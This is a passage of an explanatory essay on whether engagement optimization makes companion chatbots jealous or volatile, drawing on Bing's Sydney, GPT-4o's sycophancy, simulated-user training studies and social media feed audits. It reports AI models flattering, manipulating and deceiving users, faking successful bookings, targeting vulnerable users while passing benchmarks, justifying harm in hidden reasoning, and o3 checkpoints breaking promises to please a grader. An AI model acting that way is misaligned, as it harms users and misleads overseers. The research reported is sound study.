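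The bot quarreled with other users. In an exchange quoted in *Microsoft Responds to Feedback About Creepy AI*, it wrote, "You have tried to deceive me, confuse me, and annoy me," and added that it had "been a good Bing". According to the encyclopedia entry *Sydney (Microsoft)*, a Reddit user found that the bot turned "very hostile" when asked to look up articles about its own leaked instructions. The news site Ars Technica reproduced this. Two days later the bot told a journalist that it had spied on one of its developers, fallen in love with him and murdered him.

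Microsoft explained Bing's behavior about a week after the launch in a blog post, *The new Bing & Edge*. It had found that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or "be prompted/provoked" into replies outside its intended tone. Microsoft said this happened because long chats could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes reflected the tone of the user's messages. Later that month Microsoft limited conversations to six turns and let users choose between precise, balanced and creative tones.

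The explanation fits some cases better than others. Roose's chat was long, but he hadn't written love messages for the bot to reflect. A user could quickly trigger the hostility about the leaked instructions by asking for the right article. The six-turn limit might have tested the theory about length, but Microsoft was changing the product almost daily and doesn't appear to have published counts of hostile replies before and after the limit.

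### How accidental was it?

A student named Kevin Liu had got the bot to reveal its instructions, and Microsoft confirmed that they were genuine. In *These are Microsoft's Bing AI secret rules*, The Verge quotes a Microsoft spokesperson calling them "part of an evolving list of controls". According to *Microsoft bing ai sydney secret rules*, a copy of another Verge report, the instructions required replies to be "positive, interesting, entertaining, and engaging" and to avoid controversy. Microsoft did ask for engaging replies, but nothing on the list called for love or hostility.

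Microsoft also watched engagement. In the blog post that explained the outbursts, it reported "healthy engagement" with chat and thumbs-up ratings on 71% of rated answers, and it thanked users who tested the bot's limits in two-hour sessions. But the first hostile replies appeared within a week of the launch, which left little time for training on the new users' behavior.

What happened before the launch is less clear. Microsoft later confirmed that the bot ran on GPT-4, but it has not published the objective it used to adapt the model for Bing or what its raters preferred. The company told The Verge that Sydney was the code name of a chat experience it had been "exploring previously". Microsoft could have compared versions during that period and kept a livelier one, but no evidence shows that it did. It is therefore fair to call Sydney's behavior an "accident" only in the sense that no known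 instruction called for it and Microsoft moved to suppress it. The six-turn limit suggests that long chats were not Microsoft's top priority after the bad press, but it does not show what the company had rewarded earlier.

### Characters learned from fiction

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (*The Assistant Axis*, 2026) studied how models internally represent the assistant that companies train them to play and the many other characters they can imitate. They had three open models, Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3, play 275 roles and answer the same 240 questions in each. For every role, they averaged the model's activations, the numbers it computes while writing a reply. They then looked for the direction along which these averages differed most.

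In all three models, that direction ran from evaluators and consultants, close to the ordinary assistant, to bards, ghosts and tricksters. When the researchers used personality traits instead of roles, "calm" and "methodical" were at the assistant's end and "mercurial" and "bitter" at the other. An even temper seems to be part of what distinguishes the assistant from the other characters a model can play. The directions were nearly identical in the version of Gemma without assistant training, so the model probably learned them from its original training text.

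Lu and colleagues conclude that later training pushes a model toward the assistant character but only "loosely tethers" it there. On this account, Sydney's outbursts need no special cause, because the model already contained dramatic characters and something in the conversation brought one out.

An incomplete character description may make accidental volatility more likely. The forum post *alignment fine tuning is character writing* argues that an untuned model given a vague persona falls back on crude stereotypes, and that its author got a convincing character only by supplying a whole story. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) discusses a similar argument, that the assistant itself is an underspecified fictional character that the model fills in from its training data. Sydney's rules described a chatbot with a name it must not disclose. A model trained on many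 stories about machines with hidden selves might fill in the rest of the character from those stories. This is a guess, and nobody can test it properly without the 2023 model.

Ani's jealousy also draws on fiction. The prompt instructs the model to be jealous but contains no jealous dialogue, so the model's accusations come mostly from its training text.

### Mirroring the user's emotion

Chats from companion apps give some support to Microsoft's second reason, that the model reflected the user's tone. In *Illusions of Intimacy*, Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025) collected more than 30,000 screenshots of chats that people posted in 2022 and 2023 in Reddit forums for apps such as Replika, Character.AI and Chai. A classifier scored each message from 0 to 1 for eight emotions. The researchers estimated how much the score of a bot's message rose with the score of the user message just before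 it.

| Emotion | Rise in the bot's score per 1-point rise in the user's |
|---|---|
| Joy | 0.333 |
| Love | 0.308 |
| Optimism | 0.191 |
| Sadness | 0.166 |
| Disgust | 0.118 |
| Anger | 0.113 |
| Fear | 0.089 |
| Surprise | 0.068 |

The bots mirrored every emotion, but they mirrored joy about three times as strongly as anger. If a user's anger jumps from 0.1 to 0.9, the bot's expected anger rises by about 0.09. The bots were also less angry than their users overall. Mirroring this weak would normally make a bot slightly irritated, though a few replies could be furious without changing the average much. One user wrote that he had murdered the bot's whole family, and it answered, "You monster!" That reply is angry but not volatile in the sense used here, because the user's message warranted it.

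Chu and colleagues conclude that users usually set the tone. Users were the first to show strong emotion in seven of the eight categories. The pattern is less clear for harassment. In the first turn, 827 users and 679 bots crossed the threshold for harassing language for the first time, but in each of the next three turns more bots than users did. The four-turn totals were 1,947 for users and 2,339 for bots. The later cases may be replies in kind, as the researchers believe, but we can't tell from the counts who provoked whom. Most screenshots contain only about five turns, and people tend to post the sensational ones.

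Mirroring and optimization may both contribute to a bot's anger. Chu and colleagues call emotional entanglement a byproduct of training on human preferences, although they didn't compare the bots with untuned models. Some of the screenshots came from Chai, which was selecting replies for engagement by 2023. If users keep talking to a bot that matches their mood, selection could strengthen the mirroring, and the bot would then get angrier with angry users. An auditor who saw only that the bot's anger followed the user's would attribute it to the user and overlook the effect of selection.

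### Drift in long chats

A bot can also move away from its intended character as a conversation gets longer, which researchers call persona drift. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews earlier work in which models drifted significantly within eight rounds. A suggested reason is that the system prompt stays the same length while the conversation grows, so the prompt has less influence on each new reply.

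Length alone doesn't explain the pattern, however. Lu and colleagues simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to the assistant character when they helped with code or writing, but moved far from it in therapy-like chats and in philosophical discussions about AI. A model's position depended mostly on the content of the user's latest message, which accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell between the assistant and the other characters. The message accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply. Emotional disclosures and demands that the model reflect on its own nature had the strongest effect. Roose's questions about a shadow self were of the second kind.

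These were smaller open models with no system prompt, and AI models played the users. *ContextEcho* (2026) later tested more systems, 23 models from 10 organizations, but in the very different setting of long coding sessions. It found drift across model families. Some models drifted almost at once, some after dozens of steps, and one barely changed. A single reminder largely restored the intended manner, but summarizing the conversation to save space, as many products do, did not reliably restore it.

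Lu and colleagues also tried to stop the drift. If *h* is the model's internal state at some layer, *v* is the assistant direction with length 1, and *τ* is the lowest allowed value along it, their method replaces *h* with

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far the state points toward the assistant. If that is at least τ, nothing changes. If it falls below τ, the method adds back exactly the shortfall. This cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that assign the model a harmful persona, without lowering its scores on four tests of ability.

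The result is good evidence that leaving the assistant's range contributes to bad behavior, but an auditor couldn't use it to determine why a particular bot had left that range. Ani's jealous-girlfriend character is far from the assistant by design. The same correction would probably calm Ani, Sydney, and any bot that engagement training had made dramatic.

Drift should affect the two bots differently. Sydney was instructed to be a positive search assistant, so it could become more dramatic as its instructions lost influence. Ani was instructed to be dramatic, so drift might make it calmer, but if the chat already contains several jealous scenes, the model can go on imitating them. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) examines cases like this, where the system-level instruction for a persona is gone but the persona still appears in the conversation. Common Sense Media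 found a more worrying drift in another Grok companion, Good Rudi, which is meant for teenagers. In long chats it began replying in the voices of the adult companions and with explicit sexual content.

### What an auditor would see from outside

Nobody has put both bots through the same audit, and the original Sydney is no longer available. The table lists what an auditor would expect to see, based on the prompts, users' reports and research on drift.

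| What the auditor tries | Ani | Sydney |
|---|---|---|
| Opens a new chat with small talk | Flirtatious and possessive early on | Polite and helpful |
| Mentions a spouse in the first few messages | Jealousy, perhaps with swearing | Probably no reaction |
| Asks about the bot's hidden rules | No particular reason for anger | Hostility, even in a short chat |
| Keeps up a long, personal conversation | Jealousy continues or slowly fades | Love, accusations or threats become more likely |
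| Repeats the script on other accounts | Much the same temper | Varies with the conversation |
| Starts again after a quarrel | Jealous again at the next mention of a rival | Polite again |

With enough fresh accounts, then, an auditor could probably tell the two apart without seeing either prompt. A single transcript would be much less useful. Carlos and Roose were both married men who had talked with a bot at length and did not want a romance with it, and both bots objected. A reader who saw only the quarrels, with the names removed, would have trouble telling which bot had been instructed to act jealous. The companies' interest in engagement wouldn't help either, since both measured it.

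Ani would be easier to misjudge than Sydney. Ani was instructed in its prompt to be jealous, but a bot that had learned jealousy from engagement training would also be jealous in new chats, on every account and at the first mention of a rival. Its maker might also have a metric like "user active seconds" and a system of levels and rewards. An auditor who had only the app, and so couldn't see the prompt, could reasonably conclude that optimization had made Ani jealous.

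## Training on user approval: GPT-4o's sycophancy and simulated-user experiments

xAI told Ani to be jealous, so the prompt explains most of Ani's temper. In April 2025 OpenAI had nearly the reverse problem. Its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy, which is excessive agreement with or flattery of the user. Then an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT at the time, made the chatbot conspicuously sycophantic. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and traced the problem to its own training. The unwanted trait was flattery, not jealousy, but the case is unusually useful because the company itself explained how rewarding user approval helped produce it.

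### The reward from thumbs-up ratings

OpenAI adjusts ChatGPT's model through reinforcement learning with several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. OpenAI decides how much each signal counts. Its engineers often test many small changes separately and then combine them into one update.

The April update combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and fresher data. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably increased the sycophancy, because users sometimes favor agreeable answers. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy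 in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

Reward changes that each pass testing alone can still cause flattery when combined. Suppose a flattering answer scores 2 points lower than a frank one under the old rewards, and each of three changes adds 1 point to the flattering answer. The frank answer still leads by a point after any one change, but the flattering answer leads by a point after all three, so training reinforces the flattery it used to suppress. An auditor who then removed one change would find the two answers tied and might blame that change for the flattery, although removing either of the others would have had the same effect.

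OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment. Neither post gives figures for how often GPT-4o flattered users with and without the new signal, so outsiders can't check the diagnosis against the company's measurements.

### How a flattering version won

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than forty current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times article, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. They report that, to choose which version of the update to release, engineers made many candidates, kept the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety, and tried those on some users in A/B tests. Four employees said that users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

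HH then went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, for what the company calls a "vibe check". A member of the team told the Times that HH felt off, was too eager to keep the conversation going, and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI gave a milder account. It said that some expert testers felt the behavior was slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests, and that models didn't have to pass a sycophancy test before release. OpenAI released HH because of the positive signals from users.

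OpenAI finished releasing the new version, HH, on Friday, April 25. Users complained at once, and one got the chatbot to say that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential as a business. OpenAI changed the system prompt late Sunday to reduce the flattery and began restoring the previous version, GG, on Monday.

GG was a flawed baseline, however. It was one of the last couple of updates, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said were too sycophantic. Comparing HH with GG would therefore show only how much flattery the latest update had added. To measure how much user approval had contributed overall, an auditor would need an older version, or a copy of the same model trained without the ratings.

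Employees said daily return was one of the measures that helped HH beat the other finished candidates, but neither OpenAI nor the Times reports that the company used it as a reward during training. The candidates' flattery may have come mostly from the thumbs-up signal, and the A/B tests may merely have failed to catch it. Determining whether the tests favored flattery would require knowing how flattering each losing candidate was and how often its users came back.

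### Would approval select against conflict?

The GPT-4o episode supports the main objection to the idea that engagement optimization makes companion bots jealous. If people like agreement, optimizing for what they like should produce a bot that never starts a quarrel. OpenAI rewarded approval and picked a version that brought people back, and that version flattered users. XiaoIce's designers wanted a reliably affectionate bot, and Meta's engagement-tuned characters became more positive over time. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, fits this pattern too. It validated users less, and some complained that it felt colder. That October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and a memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

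For thumbs-up ratings, the objection seems right. A person whose companion has just accused them of cheating is unlikely to press the approving button. But "engagement" covers several metrics, and they should treat the same accusation differently:

| Metric | A flattering reply | An accusation |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | Often gets one | Probably a thumbs-down or no rating |
| Any reply | Counts if the user answers | Counts even if the answer is angry |
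| Messages that day | May add a few | Adds many if the user argues or makes up, but loses them if the user leaves |
| Return next day | Probably helps | Helps if the user comes back to make up, but hurts if the user gives up |

The table gives expectations rather than findings, but the BlenderBot experiment is consistent with them. Selecting for any reply led to more controversial messages than selecting for joyful replies.

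Of these measures, daily return is the hardest to reconcile with the jealousy hypothesis, because it is the closest to retention and HH did well on it. But an A/B test compares only the versions it includes, and nobody has described any of HH's competitors as quarrelsome. HH's win suggests that people return more for flattery than for other polite styles. It doesn't show how a jealous version would have done, and ChatGPT's users, many of whom want help with work, may respond to jealousy differently from people who have chosen a bot as a partner.

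Flattery and jealousy can also overlap. "Who were you with? I missed you" is possessive, but it also tells the user that they are wanted. A sycophantic bot will probably say yes to a user who asks "Were you jealous?" and hopes that it was. OpenAI wrote that its update had flattered people, validated doubts, fueled anger and reinforced negative emotions. The anger was the user's, so this is not evidence that GPT-4o became hostile to anyone, but it does suggest that training for approval can make an emotional conversation more heated. A user who invites drama could therefore get more of it from such a bot, partly because of their own behavior and partly because of the training.

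Users also differ from each other. People in OpenAI's A/B test liked HH, but the most vocal users hated it after release. How much each user influences training also depends on the metric. Daily return counts each person once a day, but a reward that treats every message as an example gives someone who sends 400 messages ten times the influence of someone who sends 40. In a study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the heaviest users had more emotional conversations, sometimes with pet names. If drama appeals to even some of these users, selection on messages could favor it even if most people would prefer a calm companion.

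### Training on simulated users

A company could also please both groups by giving each what it rewards. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed that a model can learn to do this without anyone telling it to. They used simulated users in four settings:

| Setting | The simulated user | What the bot learned to do |
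|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants to indulge a harmful habit, such as gambling or theft | Encourage it |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error | Claim that the booking worked, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful | Leave out the risks |
| Politics | Asks about an issue and reveals an opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

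The training began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training and behaved well in most of the test conversations. Each round worked as follows:

1. The bot talked to simulated users. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had written their backgrounds and opening messages.
2. A model playing the user scored the bot's replies.
3. The researchers kept the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring conversations and discarded the rest.
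4. They trained the bot to write more replies like those in the top group and fewer like those in the bottom group. Their method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, needs only good and bad examples, not two answers to the same message, so it suits thumbs-up data.
5. The updated bot started the next round, and the process continued until the scores stopped rising.

Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. The therapy bot came to support violence and drug use and gave advice on how to engage in them. Using larger models didn't prevent this. Williams and colleagues got similar results with Google's Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

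The researchers had set up the simulated users to reward these replies, so it isn't surprising that the bots learned to give them. The more informative result is that the bots learned this easily, without being shown any harmful replies to copy. They produced random variations on their usual answers, and the scoring favored those that went slightly further in the rewarded direction. In the same way, a companion bot that only occasionally sulks could become openly jealous over many rounds of training, if each step brought a higher score.

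None of the four settings involved a companion or jealousy, and most of the learned behavior was extreme agreement, as the flattery objection would predict. The conversations also lasted only one or two steps. In exploratory runs of up to ten steps, training was too unstable to increase the harm much further, so the experiments provide little evidence about a quarrel and reconciliation that unfold over a week.

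### Why 2% of users can be enough

In the first therapy experiments, every simulated user rewarded encouragement. This is unrealistic, because many people would value advice against a habit they want to break. So Williams and colleagues divided the users into two groups. "Gameable" users gave good ratings for harmful encouragement, and their profiles hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The other users rewarded sound advice, and their profiles suggested independence.

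The bot learned to encourage gameable users even when they made up only 2% of all users, while it gave everyone else appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of fading at even smaller shares. Targeting also emerged when the researchers changed how the profiles differed, so the bot didn't need an explicit statement that someone was gullible.

A simple calculation shows why a small minority can have this effect. Suppose an accusation raises the score by 1 point with a share p of users and lowers it by 1 point with everyone else. A bot that treats all users alike changes its average score by

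p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

if it makes the accusation. At p = 0.02 this is −0.96, so training would strongly discourage accusations. But if the bot can recognize the 2% and accuse only them, its average score rises by 0.02. The gain is small, but it is positive for any p above zero, because the bot no longer pays for annoying the other 98%. In practice the bot also has to meet enough of these users to learn what sets them apart, and a popular app has plenty of them. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, which would have been about 1.2 million people.

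This answers part of the flattery objection. Even if most users prefer flattery, a bot can flatter them while treating a minority quite differently. But this doesn't show that any group of users actually rewards jealousy. Williams and colleagues had to invent their gameable users, and an equivalent experiment with jealousy would need evidence that real people keep talking to a jealous companion or rate it highly.

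### What an audit of average users would miss

Suppose selection has led a companion bot to make accusations in 30% of its conversations with a susceptible 2% of users and in 0.1% of its conversations with everyone else. The average rate across users is about 0.7%. An auditor who runs 200 scripted conversations as an ordinary, contented user should expect 0.2 accusations and has about an 82% chance of seeing none. Running 200 conversations with a susceptible user's profile would produce about 60.

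The farewell audit by De Freitas and colleagues was closer to the ordinary case. It used short, casual chats and started each one afresh. This made the apps easier to compare but removed most of the cues a bot could use to recognize a lonely or dependent person. In the therapy experiments, those cues came partly from a memory of the user's history and character. An audit that samples subgroups could restore those cues, if the auditor can guess which ones matter.

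Standard benchmarks didn't reliably detect the exploitation either. Williams and colleagues gave their trained models published tests for sycophancy and toxicity, and even the models that had learned to exploit every user often scored no worse than before. When only 2% of users were gameable, training made no difference to the scores. Given conversations like those in training, which normally only the company has, a language model acting as judge could often spot the cruder behavior but frequently missed the subtle kind.

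An auditor couldn't establish the cause by reading the bot's private reasoning. When the researchers let a trained therapy bot think in a hidden scratchpad before replying, it almost always justified harmful encouragement as good for the user. They call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning" (RL stands for reinforcement learning). A jealous companion might similarly reason that confronting the user will make their bond more honest. Finding that sentence would show the auditor how the bot justifies its jealousy, but not whether training on a metric caused it.

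### Safety training and filtering

A company might try to keep the benefits of user feedback while training against the harm. Williams and colleagues tested this by mixing general safety examples into each round of training. Even when these made up 75% of the data, the therapy bot's harmful behavior fell only a little. The models did score better on the benchmarks, so a company that relied on those scores would have underestimated the problem.

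Filtering worked somewhat better. Another model vetoed harmful conversations before they could be used as good examples in training. The researchers tried several versions of this filter, including one that scored harm on a five-point scale and one that used vetoed replies as examples of what to avoid, but none was clearly best. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter caught most harmful conversations, but training on the borderline cases it let through could produce a harmful bot.

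The booking bot is the clearest warning for companion apps. The filter stopped it from claiming that failed bookings had worked, so it learned to make users doubt whether they wanted to book, for example by asking whether they were sure about New York in this weather. A companion company that filtered out insults and threats might similarly end up with a bot that says, "Have fun with him, I'll be fine." A filter for abusive language would not flag that message, but it could still make the user feel guilty enough to stay.

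### A habit or a pursuit of reward

A model trained on rewards may learn a habit, such as encouraging certain users, or it may learn to work out what its grader rewards and do that. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI call the second case reward-seeking. An outside observer can't easily tell the two apart, because both kinds of model behave the same way as long as the grader rewards the habit.

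The researchers separated them by changing what the model believed. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and company leaders who preferred honesty, and the other described a grader that rewarded honesty and leaders who preferred finishing the task. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task. The more their choices differed, the more the model was following its beliefs about the grader.

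They applied this to saved versions, or checkpoints, of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. An early checkpoint broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded task completion, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across fourteen coding tests, later checkpoints also tended to favor the grader's preferences more when they conflicted with those of users or developers.

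The result may not carry over to every model. In the forum post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it in Olmo 3 during a training course and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning.

A companion bot that sought reward would be hard to audit by ordinary means, because it might act jealous only where it expected jealousy to be rewarded and be pleasant with anyone who seemed to be testing it. An auditor with access to the weights could adapt Højmark and colleagues' method by teaching one copy that the company's metric rewards jealous replies and another that it rewards calm ones, then mentioning a rival to both. If the first copy reacted much more jealously than the second, that would show that beliefs about the metric drive the jealousy.

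A small gap wouldn't rule out the metric as the cause, though. A bot can develop a habit of jealousy because jealous replies scored well, without ever learning that the metric exists. This may be the more likely outcome for a companion. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to argue that reward-seeking becomes more likely as training grows more diverse, since a model that can guess what any grader rewards does well everywhere. o3's training rewarded success at difficult tasks, whereas training a companion on one metric in one kind of conversation does much less to encourage a general strategy.

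### How a trait spreads without being the target

Most arguments about what training favors are still qualitative. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a way to quantify them. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The researchers tested it in experiments on different models and training pipelines.

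For companion bots, the most useful question is what the score favored. A trait can spread because the metric rewards it or because it tends to accompany something the metric rewards. Suppose every jealous reply is 100 words long and every calm one is 40, and the reward model adds 0.01 points per word and ignores everything else. Jealous replies then score 0.6 points higher. With a drift penalty of 1, the reward-tilting formula for reinforcement learning multiplies the odds of a jealous reply by about 1.8, so a rate of 1% becomes 1.8% even though the company rewarded only length. This increase is still an optimization artifact, and the remedy would be to change how the company scores length.

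Traits can also spread because a model generalizes from one kind of behavior to others. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes adding a small amount of training data on beneficial traits to a larger mix. The resulting model became more truthful, transparent and open to correction, and it also improved in dozens of other evaluations, including some for deception and harmful advice. Training a companion bot to plead when users say goodbye might similarly make it more possessive at other times, but OpenAI's experiment concerned good behavior and doesn't show how far pleading would generalize.

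If a companion company uses a language model to score its bot's replies, some of the bot's volatility could also come from that judge rather than from users. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), hidden traits passed from a judge to the model it was scoring, even in tasks like writing numbers. The direction of this influence can also change during training. In one setting, a measure of how well the training signal lined up with the trait went from +0.26 to −0.38, so an auditor who looked only at the start would have got the direction wrong for the later part.

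### The experiment still missing

A direct test would train copies of one companion bot on different metrics and measure jealousy at each checkpoint. None of the earlier studies did all of this. Chai didn't report what its bots wrote, Pang and colleagues didn't train BlenderBot itself on the different labels, and neither Williams and colleagues nor Højmark and colleagues studied a companion bot.

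The experiment would start with one model and one mild persona, such as "a warm partner who enjoys hearing about your day", with no mention of jealousy. Researchers would train separate copies on thumbs-up ratings, whether the user replies, the number of messages, and whether the user returns the next day. They would also need a control copy trained on the same reward values in random order. If the control became as jealous as the others, the metrics would not be the cause. More likely, further training would have partly weakened the model's earlier restraint.

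Everything else about the training should stay the same, including details that seem purely technical. In one comparison from *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, a model trained with the reward summed over each reply moved about six times as far from its starting point as one trained with the reward averaged, and its replies ended up about 30 characters long instead of 79. If two companion bots differed in that way, one might act more jealous for reasons unrelated to the metrics. The researchers should therefore compare the copies after equal amounts of training and also after they have drifted equally far from the original.

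At each checkpoint, the researchers would send every copy the same messages: small talk, news of a rival, a goodbye, a request for space. Raters who didn't know which metric had shaped which copy would count accusations and pleas in the replies, and score each reply for warmth to measure swings. If accusations are rare, the researchers would need roughly 8,000 independent replies from each copy to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1 accusation per 1,000 replies to 3, at the usual 5% significance level. They would also need separate samples for users who seem secure, lonely or eager for drama, since an average could hide differences in how a bot had learned to treat them.

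If conflict only gets users to send more messages, jealousy should rise in the copies trained on replies and message counts but not in the one trained on thumbs-up ratings. If conflict also brings users back, the copy trained on next-day return should become more jealous too. If the flattery objection is right in general, every other copy should become more flattering than the one trained on shuffled rewards.

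Whether users come back is the metric that matters most to companies, and it is the hardest to include in a simulation. A simulated user can reply in seconds, but researchers have to decide what makes it return "the next day", and that decision would largely determine the result. Real return data would require either volunteers who use the bot for weeks, with safeguards for anyone who became distressed, or a company willing to train on its own records. Chai's thirty-day retention experiment was of a similar size, so a company could run this one as an ordinary A/B test, but it would then have to let someone read the messages.

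## What audits of social media feeds found about engagement and anger

Researchers have already run experiments of this sort on social media feeds. Feeds rank posts largely by how likely the user is to react to them, and critics have long suspected that this favors anger, since people often react to what upsets them. The suspicion about jealous companion bots is much the same, but the evidence about feeds is better because researchers can read the posts and often find out what a user would have seen without the ranking.

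### How Facebook came to reward angry reactions

In 2017 Facebook's users were posting and commenting less. To reverse the decline, the company began counting each of five emoji reactions ("love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry") as five likes in its ranking formula, on the theory that choosing an emoji showed a stronger response than tapping "like". According to leaked internal documents reported by Merrill and Oremus (2021) in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, Facebook cut the weight of every reaction to four likes in 2018 and to one and a half in 2020. In September 2020 it cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero.

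An employee had warned early on that favoring "controversial" posts could bring in more spam, abuse and clickbait. In 2019 the company's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news. The formula treated an angry reaction as a reason to show more of the same, even when the user meant it as a complaint. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had encouraged people to use the angry emoji to signal dislike. Chai's simplest label had a similar flaw because it counted an insulted user's reply as a success.

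Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects that Facebook did not single out anger, because it gave extra weight to all the new emoji. Click counts in a 2020 document support this. Each week, users clicked "angry" 429 million times, "love" 11 billion times and "like" 63 billion times. At five points per emoji and one per like, anger would have supplied only about 2% of the points from those three buttons. But a post that angered a thousand people would still have earned as many points as one that five thousand people liked. The promotion of angry posts was therefore an optimization artifact, a side effect of a rule that mostly rewarded "love" clicks.

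Comments may have mattered more than emoji. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that Facebook gave a substantial comment 30 points in a 2018 overhaul. A BuzzFeed post about the faults of white people drew 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* (Metz) describes an internal memo from later that year that examined whether Facebook rewarded outrage. The memo found that posts with more negative comments got more clicks, both for BuzzFeed and for thirteen other popular publishers and sites. This correlation doesn't show that negative comments caused the clicks, because a divisive subject can attract both.

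After Facebook cut the angry reaction's weight to zero, users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and their level of activity did not change. Promoting these posts had apparently not increased activity. But Facebook also adjusted other signals at about the same time and stopped counting single-character comments, so the change to the angry reaction may not account for all of the improvement. The choice of zero was not purely technical, since staff had consulted the communications team about whether 0 or 0.5 would be more "externally defendable".

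Facebook told Merrill and Oremus it was still working to understand which content creates negative experiences, so it could show less of it. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said people will find ways to exploit any optimization. A spokesman told Hagey and Horwitz that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades. The spokesman's reply is reasonable as a response to the charge that Facebook polarized society, but it doesn't address whether the formula promoted angry posts.

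### Twitter's ranked feed and the feed without ranking

Twitter, now X, let users turn off its ranking and see recent tweets from the accounts they followed in chronological order. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) used this chronological feed as the baseline in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets from their ranked feed, while the researchers retrieved the ten latest from each user's chronological feed. The users then saw all the tweets in random order and reported, for each one, which emotions the author expressed, which emotions they felt themselves, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If a tweet was political, they also reported whether it expressed hostility toward the other side.

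The table shows how the ranked feed differed from the chronological one. The unit is the standard deviation within the chronological feed.

| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Hostility toward political opponents | not asked | +0.24 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

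Twitter's ranking favored angry political tweets, although readers said they wanted those tweets less than the political tweets in their chronological feed. The company's experiments had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the site. Time spent was evidently a poor guide to which political tweets people wanted.

Milli and colleagues had expected readers to feel happier and less angry with Twitter's ranked feed, because companies test their rankings for retention and pleasant feelings ought to bring people back. Readers did feel slightly happier, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious. A company can therefore test for retention and still end up with a product that makes people angrier. The argument that engagement optimization would produce a flattering companion rather than a jealous one relies on a similar assumption. The Twitter result doesn't refute that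 argument, since a stranger's angry tweet about politics is very different from an accusation by one's partner.

The researchers also built a third feed from the tweets each person most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility than the ranked feed, but almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the ranked feed. Similarly, a company that asked users what they wanted from a companion bot might find that some wanted a jealous partner.

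The chronological feed is an imperfect baseline. People tend to follow accounts that the ranked feed has shown them, and authors may have learned to write what the ranking promotes. Both would make the chronological feed angrier and the measured effect of ranking too small. But the ranked feed can also include tweets from accounts that the user doesn't follow, so some of the difference may come from the larger pool of tweets.

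Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm*, avoided the second problem by studying which posts from followed accounts the ranking promoted. They asked 715 American users about their values, such as caring or tradition, and had a language model label the values expressed in posts. The posts available from followed accounts tended to match the user's values (average rank correlation 0.30), but the ranking tended to promote values the user rated lower (correlation −0.15).

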